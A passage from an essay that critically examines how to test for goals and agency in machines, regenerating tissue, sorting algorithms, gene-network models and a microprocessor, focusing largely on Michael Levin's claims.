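The tester can then block the usual route with a board and leave another route open. A machine that only drives towards the dock's signal will push against the board, like James's filings against the card. It is stuck in a local minimum, where every small step leads further from the goal. Levin defines intelligence partly by the ability to avoid such traps. A machine that backs away from the dock and comes round the end of the board passes this test. The tester should try boards of several shapes, because a rule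 as simple as "turn right after a bump" will get past many of them.

Disabling a part shows whether the system has another way to reach its goal. If the tester covers one sensor and the machine still gets home, it can find its way without that sensor. The headless frog passed a test of this kind when it wiped off the acid with its left foot.

Finally, the tester can move the target. If the tester carries the dock to the other side of the room and the machine follows, the machine is responding to the dock itself. If it drives to the old spot, it may be aiming at a remembered place. A machine that fails this test may still have a goal. A baby who has found a toy in one place several times will often reach there again, even after watching someone hide it in another. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the baby's behaviour is still purposive,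 and attribute the mistake to poor coordination between the baby's goals and its ways of sensing and moving.

In every trial, the tester should record the route as well as the result. A machine that wanders at random will eventually find the dock in a closed room, so reaching it is weak evidence of agency unless the machine gets there sooner than a random wanderer would. Failure is weak evidence against agency if the only other route was too narrow or the battery was flat.

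### Limbs, faces and grafts

Biologists can run the same tests on growing tissue, where the end is a form and the route is the series of forms leading to it. The axolotl, a salamander, regrows lost limbs. After losing a forelimb at the wrist, it grows a new hand, and after losing one above the elbow, it grows an elbow, a forearm and a hand, so it reaches the same form from different starting points. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, stress that regrowth stops when the correct structure is complete. A wound that merely triggered a fixed amount of growth would not produce the right limb after both cuts.

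However, a simpler rule could produce the right limb from a cut at any level, without any comparison with a finished limb. Dinsmore notes in *The Morphogenetic Influence of Grafted Tail Skin on Urodele Limb Regeneration* that experiments on salamanders and newts have repeatedly traced the information that shapes a new limb to muscle and to the dermis, the deeper layer of the skin. Perhaps the tissue at the cut carries a label for its level on the limb, and the new tissue supplies everything further out. Cutting at more levels cannot rule this out, so the tester needs an error that the rule would not repair, such as a part in the wrong place.

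In *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) disrupted a protein that pumps hydrogen ions in frog embryos, which gave the tadpoles a wide range of facial defects. Measurements of the faces over time showed that some of the defects later disappeared. *Bioelectric networks* describes how the organs took new paths and moved different distances to form a normal frog's face. If each organ had moved a preset distance in a preset direction, a displaced organ would have ended up displaced by the same amount.

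In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a craniofacial defect tadpoles correct before metamorphosis. They deformed tadpoles in four ways and compared them with untreated animals at an early and a later stage. In tadpoles treated with the drug thioridazine, the angle between the nostrils and the midline was more than 10 degrees off at first and less than 3 degrees off later. The share with severely malformed cartilage fell from over 60% to 13%. But the drug ICI 118,551 left at least 90% of tadpoles with severely malformed or missing cartilage at every stage. The researchers concluded that tadpoles of this age can reshape cartilage but cannot replace it.

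In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) found that facial defects caused by ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, stayed the same or got worse. The eyes were normally shaped at the early stage but abnormally shaped later. This is a further limit on the tadpoles' ability to repair their faces. Researchers had assumed that they could start to repair any facial defect short of the complete loss of a structure.

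Tadpoles therefore don't correct every departure from a normal face. Ivermectin may have damaged whatever does the correcting, or the tadpoles may be correcting something narrower than the whole face. The nerves of the ivermectin group looked very different from those of the thioridazine group, and Jones and colleagues suggest that the nervous system helps with the repair. A tester could try to separate the two explanations by surgically producing the same deformity in an otherwise healthy tadpole. If the tadpole corrects it, ivermectin probably damaged whatever does the correcting.

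There is also reason for some caution about the thioridazine results. Jones and colleagues count a group as corrected when it no longer differs significantly from untreated animals, so a corrected group may still be abnormal. Pinet and colleagues mention another study in which the facial cartilage of untreated tadpoles also became more alike before metamorphosis. The repair may therefore be a large-scale version of a process that happens in every tadpole. This would still be consistent with the system having a goal, since we could expect a system that corrects large errors to correct small ones too.

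Newts provide clearer evidence of alternative means. *Bioelectric networks* describes how, when the cells of a newt's kidney tubules are abnormally large, fewer of them make a tubule of the usual size. When the cells are so large that they can no longer form the tube together, each one bends around itself instead, producing the same structure by a different method.

Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which a tail grafted onto an animal's flank turned into a limb, "the structure more appropriate to its new global location". This need not mean that the body was correcting itself towards its normal plan, since a chemical signal from the flank might have caused the change. Mohanty-Hejmadi and Mahapatra report in *Studies on tail regeneration and homeotic transformation in anuran tadpoles* that vitamin A can make a tadpole's tail grow limbs as it regenerates, although limbs are not appropriate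 there.

The opposite graft counts more directly against this interpretation. Adaniya and Nishikawa (2015), in *Formation of a New Limb Bud*, transplanted limb buds onto the tails of tadpoles. A second limb bud formed beside the transplanted one as its mirror image, giving the tadpole a pair of misplaced limbs. A body that corrected each part to suit its location should have absorbed the bud or turned it into tail. The result would make more sense if the tissue were completing a pair of limbs locally, whatever the rest of the body looked like.

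### Sorting numbers with faulty cells

A surprising result in living tissue could always come from an undiscovered mechanism, so Zhang and colleagues turned to sorting algorithms, short programs whose every step is known. Normally one program rearranges a whole list of numbers, but they made each number a "cell" that ran its own copy of a rule. In the version based on bubble sort, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if its own number is smaller, and with its right neighbour if its own number is larger. In the version based on selection sort, a cell can also swap with a distant cell in its target position. In the version based on insertion sort, a cell can only swap to the left, and only once the cells on that side are in order.

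The obstacles were "frozen" cells, which did not move when their rule required it. Other cells could still move some of them, but not the rest. Zhang and colleagues sorted lists of 100 numbers with up to three frozen cells and counted the remaining errors, meaning numbers smaller than the one to their left. They also tracked "sortedness", the percentage of cells in the correct order relative to their left neighbour.

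Sortedness sometimes fell before it rose to a new high. Zhang and colleagues call this *delayed gratification*, the ability to move away from a goal temporarily in order to get closer later. They measure it as

D = (gain − loss) / loss

so a fall of 2 points followed by a rise of 3 gives a D of 0.5. Since a random walker will also retreat at times, they checked whether D depended on obstacles. In the bubble version it rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three, and in the insertion version from 1.10 to 1.19. The selection version showed no clear trend. They concluded that the bubble and insertion versions retreat more when faced with defective cells.

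This conclusion depends heavily on the measure of progress. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, two numbers are larger than their left neighbour. The bubble rule swaps the 4 and the 1 to give 2, 1, 4, 3, where only one number is, so sortedness has fallen. But if we count every pair, adjacent or not, the number in the wrong order has dropped from three to two, and two more swaps sort the list. Swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order always corrects that pair and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged, so by this count the bubble and insertion versions never retreat, with or without frozen cells. D also measures how beneficial retreats are, not how often they happen, so a higher D does not show more backtracking.

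The error counts are better evidence of what happened at the obstacles. With one, two and three immovable cells, the bubble version ended with an average of 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37 errors. Under the bubble rule, a number cannot get past an immovable neighbour, so the numbers on each side should end up sorted separately. This would usually leave two errors at the immovable cell, with the largest number from the left just before it and the smallest from the right just after it. The averages are close to two errors per immovable cell, which suggests that many numbers were permanently stuck on the wrong side.

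The selection version averaged 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91 errors with one, two and three frozen cells, as expected if only the frozen cells were out of order. Its other cells could get past the frozen ones because their rule already let them swap places with distant cells. This version handled immovable cells best, yet it showed no clear trend in delayed gratification.

The lists still have a modest goal by the definition used here. Zhang and colleagues describe the algorithms as having no feedback, because no cell checks whether a move had the desired effect. But each cell keeps comparing its number with others, so if a tester shuffled the list while the cells were running, the cells should sort it again. In the bubble version, "be in order with your neighbours" describes the goal better than "sort the list", because the cells got in order with their neighbours wherever they could move but did not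 sort the list when an immovable cell was in the way.

### Robust dynamics and the dammed river

A sceptic may object that these experiments show only robust dynamics, which biologists then redescribe as the pursuit of goals. For example, rain that falls anywhere in a valley reaches the sea, and if someone dams the river, the water rises, spills over the lowest point of the rim and reaches the sea by a new channel. The river passes the tests that vary the starting point and block the route, but few people would say that it is trying to reach the sea.

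One reply is to test the river harder. If the tester diverts the streams that feed the lake, the water stops rising and stays behind the dam, even if the rim is only a centimetre higher. The water got over the rim before because water arriving from higher ground lifted it. James's frog, by contrast, uses its own energy to swim down and away from the air in order to reach it. "Goal" is more than another word for robustness, because the claim that a system has a goal predicts what it will do at obstacles that nobody has tried yet, and the prediction can fail. It failed for the river and for the bubble version's supposed goal of a sorted list, but it held for the newt's kidney tubule.

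The sceptic is right when the tester picks the goal or the measure of progress after seeing the result, because almost any process moves towards something by some measure. The tester should therefore write down both before adding the obstacle, and check whether another reasonable measure gives the same answer, which it did not for the sorting cells.

### Goals out of reach

Greyhounds chase a mechanical hare round a track and do not normally catch it. A tester who required success would conclude that they were not chasing anything. Lee and McShea recount two versions of this problem from the philosophical debate. Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, and no feedback can come from an object that does not exist. Ehring argued in 1984 that Nagel's definition cannot handle impossible goals, because it requires a system to be able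 to find the combination of changes that achieves its goal. Lee and McShea's measure of plasticity has a similar gap because it uses only paths that reach the goal, but their measure of persistence avoids it as long as the tester can tell which moves count as progress.

Scheffler's argument works against theories in which the signal has to come from the goal itself. A feedback loop needs only a reading of the present state and a reference value, which the system may be unable to reach. The heater in the earlier example can add at most 25 degrees. If the room would be at 10 degrees unheated and somebody sets the thermostat to 40, the heater runs at full power and the room stays at 35.

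Making the room colder won't show whether a heater already at full power is controlling the temperature or stuck on, so the tester should warm the room instead. If warmer weather or a second heater raises the temperature without the first heater to 30 degrees, then by the control equation the first heater will cut its contribution from 25 degrees to 9.5, and the room will settle at 39.5. If the first heater were stuck on, the room would reach 55.

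A system sometimes fails because another is working against it. Zhang and colleagues mixed cells that sorted numbers upwards with cells that sorted them downwards, in three combinations. None of the lists ended up in order, and their sortedness settled at about 43%, 74% and 38%. Anyone who looked only at the final lists would have missed both goals. If the tester removed all the cells of one kind, the others should finish sorting, because lists with only one kind of cell did so.

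Moving the target works as a test for the greyhounds. If the operator slows, stops or reverses the hare, the dogs should adjust each time, even though they catch nothing. A tester can't move the Holy Grail, but can give a knight who is seeking it a convincing report that someone has seen it in another town, and he should then go there. A knight paid by the day to search would go too, so the tester should also check whether he keeps looking when the pay stops.

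## Training and signalling: which kind of influence works

The report about the Grail can redirect the knight because he understands it. The report would not affect a homing torpedo, but a decoy that made the right noise would turn it round. Neither the report nor the decoy would redirect a drifting log, which somebody would have to push. The kind of influence that changes a system's behaviour is therefore evidence about the system. Levin uses it to measure agency and calls this measure *persuadability*.

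### The axis of persuadability

Levin imagines an axis running from systems an experimenter can change only by force to those that a rational argument can change. He marks four positions on it with examples: a mechanical clock, a simple feedback circuit such as a thermostat, an animal that can learn, and a human being.

To change what a clock does, an experimenter has to alter its parts, which requires knowing a lot about how they work. For example, to fix a pendulum clock that runs slow, its owner needs to know that a shorter pendulum swings faster. Punishing the clock would have no effect. With a thermostat, the experimenter needs to know how to read and change the setting, but not how the system will reach it. Turning the dial to 22 degrees has the same result whether the heater burns gas or runs on electricity.

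An experimenter can train an animal with rewards and punishments without knowing how it stores what it learns, because the animal changes its own behaviour in response. A person can also change their behaviour when given a reason. Levin does not say what the experimenter has to know to persuade someone this way, but presumably it includes some of what the person already believes and cares about, since an argument seldom persuades someone who rejects its premises.

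Levin distinguishes between understanding an argument and reacting to a signal. A tester can tell them apart by changing the words and the reasons separately. Suppose the tester tells a traveller that the bridge is closed and that she should take the ferry. If she understands the argument, she will also head for the ferry when the news is worded differently, but not if she knows that the ferry has stopped running. A dog that has learned to run to the landing at the word "ferry" will run there even when there is no ferry, and will stay where it is if the tester uses a different word.

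### Prediction and control for the effort

A person who can follow arguments also responds to the other kinds of influence. To get someone out of a room, a tester could say that the building is on fire, offer money, turn up the heating until they want fresh air, or carry them out. Any of these might work, so success alone does not show where on the axis a system belongs.

Levin's criterion is that the right level of agency for a system is the one whose model gives the most prediction and control for the effort and knowledge the experimenter puts in. He offers this as an alternative to Morgan's Canon, the rule that scientists should not explain behaviour by a higher mental capacity if a lower one will do. In his July 2025 talk *Against Mind-blindness*, Levin describes claims about agency as "interaction protocol claims". Somebody proposes a set of tools for dealing with a system and uses them,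 and everyone can see how well they work. In *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, Bongard and Levin (2023) apply the same standard to whether living things are computers, and add that the answer is always provisional because a better description may be found.

Levin's main example is a pigeon that has to tell videos of dance from videos of martial arts. An experimenter who treated the bird as a mechanism would have to read the visual input from individual neurons, work out which kind of video it came from, and control other neurons to make the bird walk to a button and press it. Levin doubts that anyone will manage this in our lifetimes. But a trainer who knows nothing about the pigeon's brain can teach the bird the task, because the bird itself does the difficult work of classifying the videos and controlling its movements.

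A thermos flask, by contrast, keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold because its insulation slows the flow of heat in either direction. Levin rejects the idea that the flask knows which to do, because no model of its cognition does better than basic thermodynamics at explaining its behaviour or helping people build better flasks.

Levin gives no units for either side of the comparison, and treating it as a simple ratio would give strange results. Predicting that a pigeon will move at some point today takes almost no effort and is nearly always right, so it could score better than any serious model of the bird. The earlier pigeon example avoids this problem by fixing the task and comparing only the effort needed to complete it. A tester should do the same, and choose the task before finding out which approach succeeds.

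### What the tests of learning rule out

The tests that distinguish a trainable animal from a thermostat come from psychology. They become more demanding as the tester tries to rule out more explanations. Suppose the tester finds an unfamiliar sea creature that pulls in its tentacles when touched.

The tester first touches the creature lightly every ten seconds. If its withdrawals get smaller, it may be showing *habituation*, a reduced response to a repeated stimulus. Smaller withdrawals rule out a fixed reflex, in which the same touch always has the same effect, but they could also come from tired muscles or, in a toy, a failing battery. To check for tiredness, the tester can touch a different spot just as lightly. If the creature withdraws fully, its muscles are not tired. The tester can then jolt the creature and touch the first spot again. If the response returns without a rest, the sensor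 there was not worn out either.

*Sensitisation* is the opposite change, in which the response grows with repetition or after a strong stimulus. Fatigue can't explain this growth, but a general increase in responsiveness can, without any learning. For example, a cold car engine responds better to the accelerator after running for a few minutes.

In *associative conditioning*, the creature has to connect two events. The tester checks that a flash of light has no effect on the creature, then repeatedly flashes the light just before a touch, and finally flashes the light alone. If the creature now withdraws, it may have learned that the light goes with the touch, or the touches may have made it more likely to withdraw from anything. To find out which, the tester gives a second creature the touches without the light, and a third the same number of flashes and touches at unrelated times. If only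 the first creature withdraws when the light is flashed alone, the pairing caused the withdrawal.

This is still not evidence of a goal, because the touch comes whatever the creature does. The tester next lets the creature earn food by pressing a lever. A second creature gets food at the same moments regardless of what it does, to show whether food alone makes the creatures more active. The tester then delays the food until twenty seconds after each press, with no click or light in between. By then the creature will be doing something else, so a system that only strengthened its current movement when food arrived would strengthen the wrong one. Learning from a delayed reward therefore requires some trace of the earlier action.

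A creature that learns to press a lever for food may still be acting out of habit. Psychologists test for this by making the food less valuable. The tester feeds the creature as much as it wants, then gives it access to the lever with the food supply switched off so that it cannot learn anything new. The creature should press less from the start if it was pressing to get food, but carry on for a while if pressing has become a habit. This last test provides the best evidence of a goal, because it changes the value of the result while the lever and the training stay the same.

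### Conditioning a network of genes

Levin and his colleagues have tried some of these tests on systems far simpler than a sea creature. In *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory*, Biswas, Manicka and colleagues (2021) looked for learning in computer models of gene regulatory networks, which are sets of genes that turn one another's activity up or down through the molecules they produce. A patent application by Levin and Biswas (2022), *Methods For Modulating The Function Of Biological Regulatory Networks*, gives the details of what appears to be the same work.

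In these models each gene is either on or off. The program assigns three genes the roles of the food, the bell and the salivation in Pavlov's experiment with dogs. The "food" gene activates the response gene, but the "bell" gene at first does not. To apply a stimulus, the program flips a gene's state and holds it there while the network runs. It then releases the gene, lets the network continue running, and checks the response. In the simplest kind of memory, the response gene stays active after the stimulus ends. In associative memory, the bell gene alone activates the response after the program has stimulated the bell and food genes together.

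The procedure includes one of the controls described above. The program first stimulates the food gene alone and checks whether this is enough to make the bell gene effective. Levin and Biswas call that result transfer memory, and it resembles sensitisation more than association. The program stimulates the two genes together only if this test fails. However, the steps they list do not include a run with the two stimuli at separate times, which would show whether the stimuli must coincide.

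Levin and Biswas report memory, mostly of the simplest kind, in 32 of 35 biological networks. They report associative memory in five networks in their text, but in two in a figure legend.

Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022), in *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, repeated the tests on 35 models whose activity levels vary continuously, including networks of proteins and metabolites. They let each model settle, then held the stimulus at 100 times its previous maximum, or a hundredth of its previous minimum, for 5,000 steps. They counted a response if the average level of the response molecule at least doubled or halved, and a memory if the change lasted after the stimulus ended or if a neutral stimulus became effective. By this standard 31 of the models had memory. Three of the four that did not had fewer than four components. (Biswas and colleagues also write, in their discussion,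 that all the models had some form of memory.)

These totals are less impressive than they sound, because a model counts if any one assignment of the three parts produces a memory. A network of ten components, the average size here, has 10 × 9 × 8, or 720, possible assignments. Many fail the initial check that one stimulus works and the other does not, but a large network still has many assignments that could produce a memory. The memories also varied in how long they lasted. Of 30 networks with the simplest kind of memory, 12 lost more than half of their memories over much longer waiting times, and eight lost all of them.

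To test for habituation, Biswas and colleagues gave each network six stimuli, the first lasting 5,000 steps and each later one 1,000 steps longer, with rests in between. To count as habituation, the response had to shrink by a factor of at least 1.5 each time, so the sixth response could be no more than about 13% of the first. They could test 27 models and found at least one case in each. In the example they describe most fully, the stimulated molecule never returned to its original level, so each new stimulus was weaker than the last. A psychologist would not normally call this habituation, because the network received less stimulation and did not have to learn to respond less.

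Biswas and colleagues also tried to undo the habituation by stimulating a third molecule, and report success in 17 of the 27 models. This stimulation resembles the jolt in the sea creature's test, but as they describe their results, the response only had to stop shrinking at the earlier rate, not recover. A response already close to its minimum could therefore have passed.

### Comparison with random networks

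To check whether any network of interacting parts would have this much memory, not just those found in living things, Levin and Biswas made 100 randomised versions of each of their 35 biological networks, 3,500 in all. The amount of memory in a real network generally fell outside the middle 90% of its random versions, and real networks had disproportionately more memory. Levin and Biswas suggest that evolution favoured memory, but acknowledge that it may have favoured something else that brings memory with it.

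The continuous models are harder to interpret. Biswas and colleagues compared them with 500 random networks and found most kinds of memory more often in the biological ones. But the random networks all used one type of equation for genes, while the biological set also contained protein and metabolic models, so some of the difference may come from the equations rather than evolution. When trained on two associations at once, about half of the random networks kept both in at least some cases, compared with only two of the biological ones. The two studies' results also differ across organisms. Memory was more common in vertebrates than in invertebrates in the on-off models, but was spread evenly across types of organism in the continuous models.

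More recent work has extended the simulations. In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) trained 29 network models and found that training increased a measure of how much more a network is than the sum of its parts. The journal published an erratum in February 2026. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, a preprint from September 2025, describes a method for finding stimuli that erase a memory without changing the network's connections.

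All these conditioning experiments were computer simulations. Lissek (2025), writing about memory in single cells, also attributes the evidence for associative memory in gene networks to modelling studies. Biswas and colleagues warn that their networks were simulated in isolation and may behave differently inside an organism. Levin said in his 2025 talk that molecular networks inside cells are capable of Pavlovian conditioning, which is more than the simulations can show. He added that his laboratory was building devices to train these networks. He has also disclosed research funding from a company that hopes to use such abilities in medicine, which makes tests by independent groups more valuable.

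The simulations also do not yet show that training takes less knowledge or effort than rewiring. The pigeon's trainer needed to know nothing about neurons, but the researchers had complete equations for every network and found the effective stimuli by trying the possible combinations. They therefore used more knowledge than most people who rewire a real cell have. Levin could fairly reply that this work was needed only to discover the stimuli, and that a doctor who later gave two drugs together would not have to repeat it. Whether the doctor would gain anything over gene therapy depends on what happens in real cells.

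### Learning without a goal

A system can learn and still have no goal. A light switch has the simplest kind of memory in these studies, because the lamp stays on after the finger is removed. *Improvement of the memory function of a mutual repression network* (2019) links memory in cells to bistability, in which a system has two stable states and a brief signal can move it from one to the other. Sevlever, Waisman and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent memory in network topologies following temporary stimuli*, found that circuits with positive feedback can sustain long-term memory. Such a circuit may resist small disturbances around each of its states, but a ball in a bowl with two hollows does the same and has no goal.

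Associative memory needs hardly more machinery. Levin and Biswas describe a circuit with a memory element M, which the two stimuli switch on when they come together. If F is the food signal, B the bell and R the response, the rules can take this form:

M switches on when F and B are on together, and then stays on.

R is on when F is on, or when B and M are both on.

Before training, F produces the response and B does not. Presenting F alone, B alone or the two at different times changes nothing. After a single pairing, B produces the response by itself. The circuit would pass every control in the sea creature's conditioning test, but it does not act to restore any state. If a tester switched M off, it would stay off until the next pairing. A garage door would learn in the same way if it accepted a new remote control after somebody had pressed it together with the old one.

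Levin has a good answer to this example, because under his criterion the garage door does not count as an agent just because it can learn. The two rules already predict everything it does, so a story about what the door wants would add nothing. He also lists pursuing goals separately from associative memory and the capacity for reward and punishment in his basic marks of a "Self". But this makes the order of his four positions misleading. The thermostat has a goal but cannot learn, and the circuit can learn but has no goal, so neither is simply further along than the other. Levin says himself that cognition is not a single quantity, and the patent application calls the axis multidimensional. A tester should therefore report the results for goals and for learning separately.

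None of the gene-network experiments described here included a reward. The network gained nothing when the response gene was active, and nobody tested whether the network would change its behaviour to obtain a result. The experiments show association at most, which is less than the sea creature showed when it pressed the lever for food.

### Easy to control, hard to control

A driver can control a car with very little effort and no knowledge of engines, yet there is less reason to attribute a goal to the car than to the thermostat in its dashboard. The criterion can handle this case if the tester asks which model explains the control, and not just how easy the control is. A mechanical model is enough to explain the steering, and the car does not correct its course when the driver lets go of the wheel, because the driver was making the corrections. The pigeon, by contrast, keeps choosing correctly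 after the trainer has left the room.

The more serious problem is an agent that does not want to be influenced. A prisoner on hunger strike may refuse every offer, ignore threats and have an answer to every argument, so that the guards can move her only by carrying her. If we judged only by how she can be controlled, we would class her with the clock, even though her refusal is one of the clearest signs of a goal that she could give.

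Levin can reply that his criterion also counts prediction. A guard who understands what a hunger striker is demanding can predict that she will turn down a better meal but eat if the prison meets her demand. No mechanical model the guards could build would predict both. The reply is weaker for an agent that also hides its plans. A good poker player tries to be unpredictable, and an opponent who models her beliefs and desires may guess her next bet no better than by tossing a coin. That model still predicts that she will change her style once somebody starts to exploit it, so the tester may have to look at what she is trying to achieve over an evening rather than at single bets.

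Levin could also say that a low score may reflect the observer's limitations, since he treats every estimate as relative to an observer and open to revision. That is a reason not to conclude too quickly that the prisoner lacks agency, but it applies equally to the thermos, because nobody can try every possible way of influencing a thermos. The difference is that the guards can successfully predict the prisoner's behaviour with a goal-based model, while nobody has such a model for the thermos. Failure to train a system counts against its agency only to the extent that the tester has shown that the system could sense the signals, could do what the training required, and would normally work for the reward.

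## What physical instruments and information measures miss

The guards can predict the hunger striker because they have listened to her demands. They could not have learned what she wanted from a voltmeter on her skin, and Levin thinks that physical instruments in general have this limitation. In a November 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Michael Levin*), he said that physics always finds mechanisms and never finds minds because it "uses low-agency tools", such as voltmeters and rulers. A *low-agency tool* is an instrument that registers a physical quantity and has no goals of its own. He said that you have to use a mind to see minds, because there must be some resonance between the interface and whatever the observer hopes to find.

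Levin illustrates this with someone who comes into a room and explains a beautiful mathematical proof. A physicist standing nearby reports that air moved from the speaker's mouth to the listener's ear, tiny hairs in the ear bent, and electrical signals travelled to the brain. Levin does not dispute any of this, but he says the more important part of the conversation belongs to the mathematics department. He also holds that someone who understands a system should be able to do something new with it, such as helping a person who has lost a finger.

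He grants that physics is useful in such cases, but adds that if physicists extended their subject to cover things like the proof, we would stop calling it physics. This makes part of his claim true by definition, since no discovery of a goal could then count as a discovery in physics. The part about tools is more interesting, because a tool such as a ruler stays the same when a psychologist uses it.

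### Three claims about instruments

Levin's remark could mean that a single reading of a physical quantity never shows a goal, or that a physical description leaves out the level at which a system's behaviour is easiest to predict and change. Taken literally, it means that only a mind can detect a mind. These claims need different evidence, and the first two could be true even if the third is false.

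The claim that a single reading can't reveal a goal is correct, because a goal concerns what the system would do if something disturbed it. A thermometer in the heated room of the earlier example reads 19.5 degrees, and a thermometer in an unheated room might read the same on a mild day. But a mind that only watches can't detect a goal either. People watching Marken's cars could not pick out the follower until they moved the mouse.

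The proof illustrates the claim about levels. Suppose the speaker gives the same proof in French to a bilingual listener, or writes it on a blackboard. Almost everything about the physics changes, but the listener can draw the same conclusions. If the speaker instead reverses one inequality, the sound hardly changes, but an attentive listener objects. A physicist could describe each case in terms of air pressure or light, but would have no reason to group French speech with chalk marks, or to expect such a strong reaction to one wrong word. Someone who knows that they are all proofs has a reason to do both. A microphone would still record the listener's objection, so it isn't the wrong instrument.

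### A chip that anyone can measure completely

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much a researcher could learn from complete physical data. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's early games console. Other engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out all its connections and written a simulator. The simulator gave Jonas and Kording the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which nobody has for a brain. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and lacked the hardware for the controls.

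Engineers already have a good explanation of this chip. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as an adder that sums two numbers. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead a researcher to this hierarchy.

They began with lesions. Neuroscientists study damage to one part of a brain in order to learn what that part does. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time by forcing each into its "on" state, and checked whether the game still got as far as drawing its first frame. For 1,560 transistors, the damage stopped all three games. For another 200 it stopped two games, for 186 it stopped only one, and for 1,565 it made no difference. (These counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

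Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" because only that game fails to start without it. The transistors carry out small, general operations, such as part of an addition, and presumably Donkey Kong needs one of these operations to start up and the other games do not.

The other analyses also found real patterns that explained little. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording show directly helps set it. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, which suggested that they worked independently, but the activity of 64 together was far from independent. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms much like those of a brain. Neuroscientists often take such rhythms as clues to how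 a region computes, but in the chip they were by-products.

Some of the methods recovered a few facts. An analysis of Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another's future, correctly indicated that the chip's registers (small stores for numbers) affect its accumulator, which collects results. During Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although physically the chip has only one.

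Jonas and Kording offer several reasons why these methods did not reveal the hierarchy. The games made the chip do many things at once, so the effect of a lesion could not be tied to any one operation. Lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single sum. The method that reduced the activity to six signals could find only linear relations, and it did not test for parts nested inside larger parts. Jonas and Kording also had no theory to guide them. They write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

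Brown (2014) makes a similar point with cruder damage in an earlier parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers and finds that those that cannot display video properly all have damage to the video card. This finding is correct and would be useful to a repair shop, so lesions can locate a function when the damage covers a whole working unit. But Brown doubts that a map of such units amounts to understanding how the computer works, and Jonas and Kording agree.

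The microprocessor study supports Levin's claim that a complete physical record can leave out the useful level, but not his explanation for it. The measurements were perfect, and an engineer who suspected there was an adder could have confirmed it from the voltages alone. The researchers lacked a hypothesis and a way to isolate the operation it described.

The study also examined how a chip processes information, not whether it pursues a goal, and measuring inside the chip may be the wrong way to detect a goal. Suppose the same chip ran a program that kept a room at 20 degrees. Lesions would identify many transistors needed to keep the room warm, but many of these would also be needed to run Space Invaders. A tester could get good evidence of the goal within an hour, without examining the chip, by opening a window and using a thermometer to check whether the room stayed near 20 degrees.

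### What rulers, thermometers and dyes can show

That thermometer is as low-agency as a tool can be. Powers also measured his subjects' control using positions on a screen that a ruler could have measured. Those positions were evidence of a goal because he used them to test a guess about what his subjects were controlling.

Levin could answer that a mind was still involved, since somebody had to make the guess. But minds also design the experiments that find mechanisms. If planning a measurement counts as using a mind, then physicists have always used minds, and their tools cannot be the reason they find only mechanisms. Once the plan exists, some of the work does not even need a person. Marken's "mind reading" program, for example, only has to compare three correlations.

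Some of the best evidence against the claim about tools comes from Levin's own laboratory. All cells keep a voltage across their outer membranes, and Levin and his colleagues stain embryos with dyes whose fluorescence depends on that voltage, so the dyes serve as voltmeters. In early frog embryos, the dyes reveal a pattern that Levin and his colleagues call the "electric face". Before the genes that divide the face into regions turn on, this pattern shows where the eyes and mouth will form.

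This picture alone might be no more informative than the rhythms in the microprocessor, so the biologists also changed the pattern. According to *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, a paper on the medical uses of this research, they can change it with drugs, with light, or by making cells produce extra ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through the membrane). The face then develops differently in predictable ways. *Exploring Instructive Physiological Signaling with the Bioelectric Tissue Simulation Engine* also describes the voltages as determining both the shape of the face and where its genes are active. *Inwardly Rectifying Potassium Channel Kir2.1 and its “Kir-ious” Regulation by Protein Trafficking*, a review, reports that frog embryos developed abnormal eyes and jaws when given mutant versions of one channel found in patients with a rare syndrome, and that voltage measurements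 pointed to the altered voltage as the cause.

In Levin's most striking example, his group injected RNA for a potassium channel into frog embryo cells that would normally have become gut. The cells formed an eye with a lens, a retina and an optic nerve, and when there were too few injected cells to build it alone, untreated neighbours helped form it. Potassium channels normally make the inside of a cell more negative, but *Genome‐wide analysis reveals conserved transcriptional responses downstream of resting potential change* reports extra eyes after cells produced a channel with the opposite effect. Both results make sense if an eye forms near a particular voltage, which some cells would have to become more negative to reach and others less negative.

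These experiments are strong evidence that the voltage pattern helps to cause the anatomy, but weaker evidence that it works as a reference value. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* implies that it does by describing such patterns as stores of rough anatomical set points. The pattern could instead work like a stencil, which determines a shape without comparing it with anything. A tester could distinguish these possibilities by altering the pattern, letting the altered face form, and then displacing part of it. If the pattern acts as a reference value, the tissue should restore the altered face rather than the normal one, whereas if it acts as a stencil, the displaced part should stay where it is.

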